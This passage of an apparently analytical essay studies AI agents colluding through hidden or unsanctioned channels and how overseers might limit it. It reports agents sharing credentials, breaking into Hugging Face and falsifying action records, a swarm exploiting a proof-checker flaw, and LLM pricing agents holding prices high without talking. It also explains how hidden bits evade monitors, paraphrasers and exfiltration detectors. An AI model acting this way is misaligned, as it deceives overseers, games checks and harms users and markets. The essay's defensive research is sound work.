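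- **10 July:** An agent posted working Hugging Face credentials in the morning.
- **11 July:** The same agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems at about 04:40.
- **20 July:** OpenAI collected the copy of the board that METR later read.

A monitor that read the board from the start would have had more than two days' warning of the break-in, including about 19 hours after the credentials appeared. METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so its report does not establish whether anyone read the board at the time. In any case, undetectable messages were not the obstacle. A text monitor works only on the channels it covers, and these agents were not supposed to have any channel.

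In an earlier case, anyone could have read the messages online. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes some 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a web-search task and used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. The researchers who discovered the posts date the incident to mid-June and report that activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because OpenAI intervened.

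### A channel that carried both a cheat and objections to it

In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published in September 2026, Google DeepMind had 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro try to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents' official channels were a public message board, private messages and a shared library that automatically published every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating.

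Clark recounts that the agents had correctly solved 37 problems after about an hour. One of them then found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. Nine agents exploited the flaw readily and five more did so after hesitating. Some had seen false proofs enter the library and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff, while others kept losing problems to cheating solutions that took a fraction of the effort. 24 agents refused to cheat and objected, and the remaining 62 never noticed.

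The objectors used the same channels that had spread the cheat. They warned other agents in private, protested on the public board, demanded disqualifications and proposed repairs to the checking program. None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could not remove false proofs from the library, and nobody was reading the organisers' feedback channel as the reports came in. Several agents were explaining in plain language what had gone wrong, so a human monitor would not have needed to detect anything subtle, but would have had to act within half an hour.

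The Indian Express quotes the paper's warning that depriving agents of legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels". The researchers recommend attractive, structured channels that overseers can audit and monitor. The OpenAI incident fits this warning, because agents meant to be isolated built a board of their own. But those agents had other reasons to look for help, including tasks that could not be solved as intended.

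The DeepMind experiment did not test the warning directly, because it had no comparison group without official channels. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the work as a case study rather than a benchmark, and notes that the researchers had set out to study collaboration, not cheating. Another group of agents could have quite different proportions of cheats and objectors. Still, the recommendation seems sensible for text monitoring, which only works if agents write where the monitor can read.

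### What colluders lose by hiding

If overseers read every channel, agents like OpenAI's would have to hide their messages and would lose much of what made the board useful. The average file on the board took about 180 posts, and the sample posts in METR's report hold roughly 1,000 bits each. If agents could hide one bit per word in ordinary prose, they would need about 180,000 words, the length of a long novel, to pass on an average file.

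Hiding the conversation would also make recruitment harder. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours because they came across it and could read it. Agents would not come across a well-hidden conversation, so a newcomer would have to know or guess that a partner was willing to collude, and then have the right key or follow a procedure to establish one.

Monitoring would hinder simple agreements much less. Ghanem assumes that one to three bits per round will usually be enough for collusion in his settings. Monitoring could therefore seriously hinder a project like the attack on Hugging Face while barely slowing a price cartel. Hiding their messages also protects colluders from honest agents, who cannot report messages they don't recognise as collusion. The 24 objectors in the DeepMind experiment could protest only because they could see the cheating.

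How overseers use a monitor may affect whether agents learn to hide their communication or reasoning. Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models developed hidden communication through training against an overseer. The OpenAI agents, by contrast, went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in disguising their written reasoning. One of several possible explanations METR offers is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on that reasoning. This explanation is a conjecture, but it is a reason to use a text monitor's findings to investigate and stop agents, and to be wary of training agents to satisfy the monitor.

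## Rewording messages and restricting their form

An overseer that relays the agents' messages can reword them or restrict their form. The undetectability theorems don't cover this case, because they assume a monitor that only reads the messages.

### Counting the possible messages

A message that can take only *K* different forms carries at most log₂ *K* bits. Pandey and colleagues give a short proof. The information a message carries about its sender can't exceed the message's entropy, which is at most log₂ *K*, reached when all *K* forms are equally likely. Neither a cleverer code nor a shared key raises this limit. A shared key changes what each form means to the receiver, but the receiver still sees one of the same *K* forms.

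Suppose the platform hosting the two coffee-grinder sellers replaces their free remarks with a form. Each seller ticks one of three boxes for stock, one of three for delivery times and one of three for demand. There are 27 ways to fill in the form, so it carries at most 4.75 bits. A 20-bit instruction would take at least five forms and leave almost no room in them for true news about the business. A single 20-word remark in free prose could hold the same instruction at one hidden bit per word.

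The count has to include everything the receiver can observe. If a seller may submit its form at any minute of the hour, the choice of minute can carry another log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits, more than the form itself. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, lists four channels that remain under a ban on free-form data: the timing of requests, the length of outputs, whether the agent makes a request at all, and its choice among several legitimate summaries, phrasings or orderings. The design sends requests in batches at fixed times, pads outputs to standard sizes, imposes templates on sensitive outputs and caps the volume of traffic. On the sellers' platform, an hourly batch would remove the choice of minute, and a rule that every seller must submit a form each hour would remove the choice of whether to send one. The stated goal of *AgenticOS* is to reduce the leakage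 through these channels to a low rate that overseers can model and monitor, and it does not claim to close them completely.

### Paraphrasing

A less drastic option is to let the agents write freely and have a language model reword each message before passing it on. If the model turns all four of the seller's ways of reporting steady sales into the same sentence, the recipient can't recover the two bits encoded in the choice of phrasing.

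Motwani and colleagues prove that, under ideal paraphrasing, the hidden channel's capacity is at most the semantic entropy of the messages, which is their entropy when all wordings of the same meaning count as one. An ideal paraphraser chooses its words based only on the meaning, so nothing encoded in the original wording can reach the receiver. The receiver learns only what the meaning reveals, which is at most the entropy of the meaning. If a seller can choose freely among eight pieces of news to report, that choice can still convey three bits, however thoroughly the overseer rewrites the sentences.

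The overseer could also alter the meaning of messages, but Motwani and colleagues point out that it would need detailed knowledge of the task to do so safely. For example, if an agent orders its work according to events the overseer can't see, the overseer can't tell whether the order reflects those events or a hidden message. Changing a message's meaning can also leave the sender and recipient with different histories of the same conversation. Even ordinary paraphrasing adds delay, and some content, such as a price or a line of code, has to arrive exactly as written.

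Early tests of paraphrasing were encouraging. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), Roger and Greenblatt reported that, under the right conditions, it limited even their best encoding schemes to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A kilobyte is roughly 170 English words, so a 20-bit instruction would take over a thousand words. But a scheme they didn't test might get more through. Pandey and colleagues cite later work by Mathew and colleagues on hidden communication that emerges from optimisation and resists paraphrasing.

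A more recent comparison is less favourable to paraphrasing. Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, trained decoders to guess colluding agents' hidden state from their transcripts and measured how much more often the decoders were right than the best blind guess. Paraphrasing the messages reduced this advantage from 0.315 to 0.241, or by only about a quarter. Auditing the messages without changing them left it at 0.315, while forcing them into a fixed schema reduced it to zero. The agents ran on small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so the exact numbers may not hold for stronger ones.

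The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. Roger and Greenblatt tested schemes that hid information in text, whereas agents in Tailor's tasks could also signal through their choice of plan or tool, which a paraphraser is supposed to preserve. Paraphrasing therefore seems worth doing where the hidden content is mostly in the wording. The semantic-entropy limit is the only guarantee, and an overseer can rarely calculate it for a real conversation.

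### What a passive audit leaves undetermined

Pandey and colleagues argue for restricting messages by showing that an overseer can conclude little from messages that look right. In their example, a personal assistant runs on a user's device, reads the user's private records and delegates routine work to a cloud agent. An auditor at the boundary sees every outgoing message but not which private record lies behind each one, because showing the auditor the records would disclose them.

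The paper illustrates how much such an auditor can miss with two senders whose messages each contain a route for an incident report and a spare bit. The route gives the report's priority and the team that should handle it, and is one of 16 equally likely options. The honest sender fills the spare bit at random, so its message reveals log₂ 16, or 4 bits, about the report. The leaking sender copies a private fact into the spare bit, so its message reveals 5. Both route every report correctly, and an auditor can't tell them apart even with the correct route for every message.

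This holds well beyond the example. If an audit fixes the distribution of messages for every state of the task, then with a fixed receiver it also fixes every task score based on the route and the receiver's action. The messages can still carry any amount of private information between a minimum, which is what they reveal about the task, and a maximum that depends on how much freedom the honest messages leave. The audit determines this amount only if, in each state of the task, either the sender has nothing else private to reveal or the task fully determines the message. An overseer can impose the second condition but has little control over the first.

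The routing experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct measured the problem using 64 invented incident records. The informed monitor knew the sender's method.

| Sender | Reports routed correctly | Private bit recovered | Informed monitor's AUC, 1 message | Informed monitor's AUC, 16 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 98.90% | 49.90% | n/a | n/a |
| Slightly alters the honest distribution | 98.60% | 100% | 0.645 | 0.972 |
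| Keeps almost exactly to the honest distribution | 98.95% | 97.72% | 0.504 | 0.540 |

The first colluding sender got the private bit through in all 8,192 test rounds with almost no loss of accuracy, so a monitor couldn't have detected the collusion from its task score. The sender was much easier to detect when the monitor pooled 16 messages. With an alarm threshold that flagged 1.6% of honest groups, the monitor caught 56% of the colluding ones, though there were only 64 groups of each kind. Pooling barely helped against the sender that kept to the honest distribution. If anything, these results overstate how well a real monitor would do, because the test monitor could calculate how likely the model was to write each message for each of the 64 possible records, which a real monitor usually couldn't.

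Making honest agents more discreet improves privacy but also leaves the monitor less to detect. In a balanced version of the task, the first colluding sender's departure from the honest distribution is proportional to how much honest messages already reveal about the private bit. Honest messages revealed an estimated 0.74 bits of information about it when the prompt asked the model to include the private administrative details, and an estimated 0.26 when the prompt forbade them.

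### A canonical interface

As a remedy, Pandey and colleagues test a canonical interface, a filter that replaces all messages with the same task-relevant meaning with one fixed form. Their filter extracts the route from each message, using the same rules as the receiver, and forwards a standard string for that route. If it finds no valid route, it forwards the word REJECT. The filter therefore has 17 possible outputs, and it discards the rest of the message, including a free-text summary.

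The receiver used only the route, so its decisions stayed the same in all 57,344 comparisons. For the sender that had leaked the private bit every time, the rate of recovering that bit fell from 100% to 49.95%, no better than guessing.

The task restricts the filtered message more than the limit of 17 forms does. Those forms could still carry about 4.1 bits, too many to explain so large a drop. When the sender names the correct route, the task determines the filtered message, which reveals only the route. Hidden content can therefore survive only in routing errors, and the colluding sender misrouted 115 of 8,192 reports (1.40%).

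Let ε be this error rate and *K* the number of outputs. Someone who knows the correct route can learn two further things from a filtered message. The first is whether the sender made an error, which is worth at most *h*(ε) bits, where *h* is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. The second, if there was an error, is which of the other *K* − 1 outputs the sender chose. The private information in a message is therefore at most

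*h*(ε) + ε log₂(*K* − 1).

With ε = 0.014 and *K* = 17, the two terms are about 0.107 and 0.056, which gives 0.163 bits per message.

A tighter limit applies to a single private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 within every route. To reveal such a bit with certainty through a filtered message, the sender must produce a different output for each value, and only one of those outputs can be the correct route. The sender therefore misroutes half of the reports it uses this way, and so reveals at most two bits per error. Pandey and colleagues prove that no partial or keyed version of this scheme does better on average. The limit is 2ε, or 0.028 bits per message. Allowing for sampling error in the measured error rate raises it to 0.033.

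The smaller figure applies to a particular balanced fact about the user, such as whether a record contains some diagnosis. The looser limit of 0.163 applies to colluding agents passing instructions to each other, because their choice of wrong route can also carry information. At that rate, a 20-bit instruction would take at least about 120 messages. Both limits are cautious because they assume that the receiver already knows the correct route, which it often won't.

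The limits are useful to an overseer partly because a sender can leak more only by misrouting more. An overseer that later learns the correct routes can count the errors, as in ordinary quality control, without having to guess what the sender was hiding.

This advantage disappears if nobody can check the answers. Only the seller knows whether demand is steady or rising, so it can tick whichever box suits a hidden instruction, and nobody will detect a false answer. The limit for the sellers' form is then the full 4.75 bits, minus the bits used for checkable facts, such as delivery times that customers can confirm. The interface would still prevent the sellers from openly proposing a price rise, because the form has no box for one. But the overseer would have to keep the original messages to find out whether any seller had tried.

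The filter must also be trustworthy, and the receiver must need only the filtered fields. The experiment covers one small model and one invented task, but the limits are theorems and hold for any sender, with or without a key, once someone has measured its error rate.

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, practical interface for agents that deal with strangers. It places two filters around a user's agent. One converts incoming messages into validated fields in a closed protocol for the task, which strips out persuasive framing, false urgency and embedded instructions. The other reduces outgoing data to the level of detail the task requires. The filters are meant to protect users from manipulation and loss of privacy, but they also reduce the number of forms a message can take, so they would narrow a hidden channel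 between colluding agents.

Cryptographers have a similar tool called the reverse firewall, which Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz introduced in 2015. It rewrites the messages that a possibly compromised machine sends so that they can't leak secrets. Pandey and colleagues compare their interface to a reverse firewall, and note that the attacks these firewalls address produce output with the same distribution as honest output, which is also what defeats a text monitor. The comparison is limited because ordinary prose has no exact rules for which messages are equivalent, as a cryptographic protocol does.

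### Messages that carry a proof

A filter that rewrites messages has to interpret them. The Tailor protocol instead requires the sender to show that its message follows the rules. A message enters the shared record only if a small verifier program accepts it, and an agent's partners never act on a rejected message.

The sender first reduces the permitted task information to a compact structured summary. Fixed rules then turn the summary into text, so the sender can't choose the wording. The verifier checks that the message follows the current policy, continues the existing record, fits the schema and uses the standard form for tool calls and metadata. It also checks a cryptographic proof, or an attestation from trusted hardware, that the sender computed the message as prescribed. Where the rules require a random choice, the sender must use a public source of randomness.

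The resulting guarantee limits the total information that the accepted messages reveal about the agents' hidden state. This total is at most the sum, over all turns, of what each summary reveals and a budget for channels that the verifier does not fully close, such as timing and tool use. Hypothetically, if each summary can leak 0.1 bits and the budget for everything else is 0.05 bits a turn, then 100 turns leak at most 15 bits. The true total may exceed the certified limit if the designers underestimate any of these amounts, such as how much information timing can carry.

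Tailor also proves that when an agent may pick any of *M* acceptable plans, colluders that can use this choice reliably will transmit at least log₂ *M* bits, however strictly the protocol controls wording and format. Eight acceptable plans are enough for three bits per turn. To prevent this, the protocol uses public randomness to choose among the plans. This works if the verifier can tell which plans are acceptable and the plans are equally good. In open-ended work, deciding which plans are acceptable is often most of the task, and an agent that lists them can still send information through its choice of which plans to include.

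The measurements fit this pattern. In synthetic tests with every control in force, the decoder did no better than blind guessing. In the broader tests with open models, its advantage ranged from 0.02 for summarisation and 0.04 for group decisions to 0.13 for tool use and 0.35 for both planning and negotiation. Of these tasks, negotiation most resembles two sellers discussing their business, so the protocol looks weakest in the kind of conversation a price cartel would have.

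The tests against attackers that adapt their strategy are harder to interpret. The highest decoder advantage was only 0.05, but the paper also gives a worst-case leakage estimate of 2.585 bits, which is log₂ 6, the information in a free choice among six alternatives. Because the two measures conflict, the low decoder advantage is weak evidence that such attackers can't communicate.

Proofs are also slow to produce. With a proof for every message, the median delay was 27.5 seconds per turn, so ten remarks between the sellers would take more than four and a half minutes. That is acceptable for a weekly exchange about stock. But a single machine working in sequence would have needed about 20 days to produce proofs for the roughly 63,000 messages that OpenAI's agents posted in about five days in July 2026. For interactive work, Tailor suggests proving only about one turn in six, which cuts the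 median delay on the other turns to a third of a millisecond. The verifier still checks the form of the unproved messages, but it has to trust the sender about how they were computed.

### Checking that text was honestly sampled

Public randomness can also limit the choice of wording in free text. A language model picks its tokens using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can rerun the process and should get almost the same text. A message that might have been worded in millions of ways then has essentially one correct wording, but it is still ordinary prose and the receiver can use all of it.

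*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) builds a security system on this fact. The system is meant to catch an attacker who has taken over a server and smuggles out the model's weights, the numbers that define the model, by hiding them in answers to customers. A separate log records every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated, trusted server regenerates a random sample of the answers and looks for tokens that the seed should not have produced. The attacker must not be able to predict which answers the system will check, or the attacker would hide data only in the others.

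This check can expose schemes that no reader of the text could detect. A perfectly secure scheme gives messages the right distribution, but the message it sends will usually differ from the one the recorded seed would produce. The overseer can see the difference because it has information that a text monitor lacks. It must also make sure the seed was fixed in advance, since the sender could otherwise choose its message by choosing the seed.

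Some freedom remains, because computers round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next and honest answers sometimes fail to match their seeds. The system has to tolerate these mismatches, and an attacker can hide data among them. The counting principle applies again. If *N* different answers would pass the check, an answer can reliably carry no more than log₂ *N* hidden bits. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, for a model called Qwen3-30B-A3B, their detector reduced the information an attacker could smuggle out to under 0.5%. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. (The paper gives the false-alarm rate for this result as 10⁻² in one place and 10⁻²% in another, a hundredfold difference.)

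False alarms are a serious problem over long periods. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports that between 41% and 87% of complete honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatch. The paper also tests a simple way to apply the earlier detector, raising an alarm at the first token it classes as dangerous. Over 250 answers, this rule raised an alarm on nearly every honest server and missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seeds. Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both papers, so this correction comes from within the same line of work. The earlier paper had left open how to combine evidence from many answers.

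The new method treats monitoring as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and, after each answer, bets that suspicious mismatches are more common than they were on a trusted server. It raises an alarm if the stake reaches 200. If the server is honest, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 1 in 200 for calibration errors limits the total chance of a false alarm to 1%. This limit holds only while the prompts, model and software stay as they were during calibration, so the overseer may have to calibrate again after an update.

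On all four models tested, the method caught every simulated attack by an intruder without the seeds, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seeds could limit their changes to places where honest mismatches are common. The method caught all of these attacks on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 hidden bits per token, but none on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030. Based on the reported mismatch rates, 250 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B contain about 70,000 tokens, so an attacker could have sent roughly 2,100 bits unnoticed. That is a negligible part of a model's weights, but enough for sixteen 128-bit keys or a hundred of the sellers' 20-bit instructions. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could still steal small secrets at such rates.

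The method has a more basic limit when the agents themselves are the suspects. Rinberg and colleagues state that their system protects against tampered software but does not cover a model that leaks through its own intended behaviour. If a model has learned to favour certain words as a signal, the trusted server will repeat the same computation, favour the same words and find no mismatch. Motwani and colleagues add that a large enough network could in theory compute its own pseudo-random numbers from a sufficiently unusual input, without an outside source of randomness. Honest sampling therefore stops a model from controlling the random draw, but the model might do the equivalent work inside its own computation, and experiments are needed to show whether any model can.

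The check also requires each seller's firm to give a trusted party access to its agent's model, prompts and seeds. A firm that profits from the higher price has little reason to volunteer, so a platform or regulator would probably have to make this access a condition of trading.

### The cost to open-ended work

Restricting messages need not make agents perform worse. In Tailor's comparison, agents that had to use a fixed schema completed 83% of tasks exactly right, compared with 63% for agents that wrote freely. Small models often make formatting mistakes, which a schema prevents. When agents only need to pass on a route, a delivery date or an order quantity, an overseer has little reason to let them exchange free text.

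Other tasks need the freedom that these methods remove. The agents on OpenAI's message board were sharing program files and experimental results in posts of roughly 1,000 bits each. An interface that let honest agents do the same would have to allow about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different messages, and a limit of 1,000 bits per message would hardly restrict colluders. Paraphrasing would break the program files. Proofs could certify how an agent had produced a message, but a research agent makes many defensible choices about what to try next, and each can carry information. For such work, honest-sampling checks are the most promising of these methods because they leave the text intact, but they don't stop a model from signaling through its own choices.

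Narrow channels also restrict honest agents. In Google DeepMind's experiment, an interface with one standard form for each conjecture would have silenced the 24 objectors without stopping the cheating, since the false proofs spread through the shared library. An overseer that restricts what agents can send to each other should therefore leave them a free-text channel to a human. The human has to read the reports, but hidden content in them is of little use to colluders as long as no other agent can read the channel.

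## Small leaks, large harms and the agents' joint outcomes

Paraphrasers, canonical interfaces and similar tools limit how many hidden bits agents can exchange. Overseers care about this number because they expect a smaller leak to do less harm. In June 2026, Schroeder de Witt argued that this expectation can be wrong when the agents choose what to leak.

### The confinement problem

He starts from a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson published in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which needs the data to do its work. The service charges for the work, so its owner gets a copy of the bill, but the owner must not learn anything about the data. Lampson asked whether the customer can be certain that the owner won't.

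The bill is the weak point because, if the service program writes it, the exact amount can carry confidential information to the owner. For example, a program that can freely choose the last two digits can put log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, into each bill.

The customer can sometimes close this channel by writing the bill and letting the owner accept or reject it, as in modern procurement systems. But Lampson suspected that nobody could guarantee confinement in even moderately complex systems. He suggested that designers reduce the capacity of any channel they could not remove, as far as they could while keeping the system useful.

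Schroeder de Witt imagines a customer who can't write the bill because the billing routine is buried in a complicated proprietary program. The customer can tell only whether the amount looks roughly plausible. The only remaining guarantee is that the owner learns at most the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of messages.

### What ten bits can do

Suppose a credit bureau lets a lender's agent analyse its borrowers' confidential records, and a filter limits each of the agent's reports to 0.01 hidden bits. The lender wants to know which borrowers will default. Over 1,000 reports, the filter lets up to 10 bits leak. If one borrower's record holds 100,000 bits, that is a ten-thousandth of the record, which sounds negligible.

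But whether a borrower will default is a yes-or-no fact, which carries at most one bit. Ten bits can convey the answers for ten borrowers who are each as likely to default as not. If only 5% of borrowers default, each answer takes fewer bits on average. Its entropy is about 0.29 bits, so ten bits can cover about 35 borrowers.

A leak of 0.01 bits per message can also add up. One such message raises the lender's chance of guessing correctly about an evenly balanced case from 50% to about 56%, but 1,000 independent pieces of evidence of that strength about the same borrower would make the lender right more than 99.99% of the time.

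A strategic agent, unlike an ordinary program, has a reason to leak this fact rather than some arbitrary fragment of the record. The hidden channel has to carry only the answer, because the agent doesn't need to tell the lender which fact it has chosen. Both know that lenders care about default, and each can expect the other to know it. (Game theorists call an option that people settle on in this way a Schelling point.)

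Schroeder de Witt accepts that the limit on bits is still correct, but he rejects the inference from a small leak to a small harm. He may understate the limit's value, though, because it restricts how many damaging facts can leak. A bureau with 100,000 borrowers would leak the answer for a few dozen of them, who get almost no protection from the limit, but most borrowers would be well protected.

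### When a small leak does mean little harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if designers can also establish at least one of three things:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The agents lack the shared knowledge that would let both of them single out a damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most damaging fact available to the agents.

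Suppose agents want to copy a large file, and fragments of it are useless to them. An average file on the OpenAI agents' message board held about 180,000 bits. At 0.01 hidden bits per message, copying a file that size would take 18 million messages, or nearly four years at the board's pace of about 520 messages an hour. The capacity limit works here even if the agents are strategic and know exactly what they want.

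It works only because the harm is spread over the whole file. If the file contains a 128-bit key that opens something valuable, the agents can send just the key in 12,800 messages, which would take about a day. An overseer therefore has to know which short piece of the data would do the most damage if leaked, and the agents may be better than the overseer at finding it.

A medical diagnosis is a much harder case. If one patient in a hundred has the condition, the entropy of the diagnosis is about 0.08 bits. Keeping the total capacity of 1,000 messages below that would require a limit of 0.00008 bits per message, more than 100 times stricter than before.

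Even that would not be enough, because an agent could flag half of the patients who have the condition and nobody else. Its flags would convey only about 0.035 bits per patient, less than half of the entropy, but the receiver could identify half of the affected patients with certainty. Designers should use the stricter requirement that Schroeder de Witt sets elsewhere in his note, that the channel carry almost no information about the damaging fact.

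Neither of the other conditions is easy to establish for a diagnosis. Nobody can completely specify a trained agent's behaviour, so it is hard to certify that the agent is not strategic. Any two models trained on public text are also likely to know that a diagnosis is sensitive. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models reliably converged on the same salient choices in coordination games.

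He also cites preliminary work suggesting that independent agents can agree on compatible hiding schemes more reliably when they have shared files, repeated contact and common knowledge. Overseers might therefore make coordination harder by denying agents a shared memory and changing their partners often. His note reports no experiments of its own, so it does not establish how often real agents would use a tiny channel in the most damaging way.

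He concludes that a security argument has to cover outcomes as well as communication. Designers should work out which coordinated actions the agents could still take with whatever capacity remains, and limit the harm those actions could do. For example, a platform might cap how much a seller can raise its price in a day. It can also check afterwards what the agents have done.

### Reading prices instead of messages

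Economists who study cartels have long had to look for collusion in prices, because firms that fix prices rarely leave a transcript. They compare actual prices with two benchmarks, the Nash price and the monopoly price. At the Nash price, no seller could earn more by changing its own price while the others kept theirs. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the firms would charge. Prices above the Nash price are called supracompetitive.

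A high price alone is weak evidence of collusion, since costs or demand may have risen. Tests for collusion, often called screens, therefore look for behaviour that would make no sense for a competitive firm. Suppose a construction firm could have raised all its bids for public contracts by 1% without losing any contracts. A competitive firm would have raised them, whatever its costs.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes a screen for procurement auctions by Chassang and colleagues. They derived conditions that firms' bids must meet if the firms are competing, and applied the screen to real auction data. The screen requires every firm's bidding history, but no messages.

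Economists can also compare markets before and after a change. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises a study of German petrol stations in places with only two competing firms. Profit margins rose after both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. A rise in the price of oil can't easily explain this pattern, because margins are calculated after subtracting costs. The comparison is imperfect because firms choose when to adopt the software, and may do so when they expect higher margins anyway.

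In recent decades, American courts have generally required proof of an express agreement and have been reluctant to act on such evidence alone. This is partly because collusion is hard to distinguish from independent decisions that take rivals' likely reactions into account. A judge also can't sensibly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. A platform that hosts AI sellers has more freedom because it can make passing an audit a condition of trading.

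### Auditing a pricing algorithm from its data

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose such an audit, using data that the algorithm records while it is setting real prices. They avoid relying on source code because the code of a large neural network reveals little about its behaviour. They also avoid simulated markets because an algorithm could behave well in tests and badly in use, as Volkswagen's cars did with emissions.

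Their measure is called calibrated regret. For each price the seller used, the auditor asks whether some other price on the same occasions would have earned more, given what the other sellers actually charged. Let *p*ₜ be the seller's price in round *t*, *c* its cost per item and *x*ₜ(*p*) the amount it would have sold in that round at price *p*. Let σ be any rule that replaces each price with another. Over *T* rounds, calibrated regret is

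max over σ of (1/*T*) Σ [(σ(*p*ₜ) − *c*) *x*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − (*p*ₜ − *c*) *x*ₜ(*p*ₜ)].

If a seller learns to respond well to its market, its regret shrinks towards zero. A seller whose regret persists keeps passing up profit. The formula holds the other sellers' prices fixed, so it leaves out the profit a seller protects by avoiding a price war. Hartline and colleagues intend this, because fear of retaliation can keep prices high without an agreement.

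In one numerical example, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and each buyer's valuation of each product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. If the sellers collude at 0.60 and 0.66, their joint profit rises by about 7%. But the seller charging 0.66 could earn nearly 8% more by cutting its price to 0.56 while its rival stays at 0.60, so a long record of not doing so is evidence of collusion.

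The auditor has to consider a replacement for each price separately, because comparing the seller's earnings with those from the best single price can miss collusion. Suppose the seller with the lower cost can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everybody else 0.66, which is also its rival's price. It gains so much from the buyers with low valuations that no single price would have earned it more. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 each time it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

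Another flaw in the weaker comparison is that a competitor can manipulate algorithms that satisfy only that comparison into charging prices above the competitive level, as *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows.

Sales records don't show what would have happened at other prices. The 2024 audit deals with this problem by requiring the algorithm to try every price occasionally, with known probabilities. The 2025 version drops that requirement and calculates the highest regret consistent with the data. Hartline and colleagues prove that any low-regret algorithm can collect the data for the 2024 audit with only a small loss of performance.

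Both papers acknowledge a loophole in the audit. The regulator doesn't know a seller's true cost, so a seller passes if its prices make sense for any cost the regulator finds plausible. In the example, charging 0.60 when the other seller charges 0.66 would be the best response for a seller with a cost of about 0.26, and charging 0.66 against 0.60 would be the best response for one with a cost of about 0.38. If the regulator accepts any cost up to 0.30, the first seller can pass by pretending its cost is 0.26 instead of 0.10, but the second will fail. Sellers can also pass by ignoring information that would have led them to charge less.

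The loophole is limited, however, because if every seller has to pass, they can raise prices only to roughly what honest sellers with the highest plausible costs would charge. A regulator who sees the sellers' invoices can narrow the range further. This is close to the kind of guarantee Schroeder de Witt wants, because it limits the harm without requiring anyone to find the hidden channel.

### Language-model sellers that cannot talk

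There is now good evidence that language-model agents can reach prices above the competitive level without exchanging any messages. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024, last revised August 2026) put two pricing agents in a simulated market for 300 rounds in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. In each round, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and it could leave notes for itself. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer.

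The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. In one version of the instructions, they added that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability. In the other, they added that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran each version 21 times with GPT-4 and averaged the results over the last 50 rounds.

Both versions led to prices above the Nash price of 1.47. The average price was 1.69 with the reminder about undercutting. The version that stressed profitability led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and to total profits close to those of a monopoly. Agents with either version knew that a lower price usually sells more, so the reminder added no new information.

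In February 2026, the researchers repeated the GPT-4 experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, again with 21 runs and the instructions that stressed profitability. The average price was 1.79, about 22% above the Nash price. Profits were a little less than halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset finished GPT-4 runs to an early round and replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by an average of 0.039, or about 5% of the monopoly markup over cost. Replacing the plans with sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. In both cases they also erased the agent's other notes, which may have contributed to the effect.

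The agents clearly kept prices high, but the evidence that they retaliated against price cuts is weaker, and they did not punish cuts very hard. With the instructions that stressed profitability, an agent whose competitor cut its price by 1.00 would cut its own by about 0.10 in the next round, other things being equal. With the other instructions, it would cut its price by only about 0.02.

An overseer who could read the agents' private notes would have found few explicit signs of this. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans, or about one in 370, mentioned a price war.

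Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the model and the market. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the GPT-4 experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Prices exceeded the Nash price in 76% of runs with the instructions that stressed profitability, but in only 29% of runs with the reminder about undercutting.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two agents told to be patient set prices about 22% above the Nash price, and three set them 36% above. The excess fell to 11% with four agents and 3% with five. Pairing a language-model agent with an older kind of learning algorithm prevented sustained collusion, apparently because the older algorithm could not interpret the other agent's cooperative pricing. A platform could therefore reduce this kind of collusion by attracting more sellers or a wider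 variety of pricing software.

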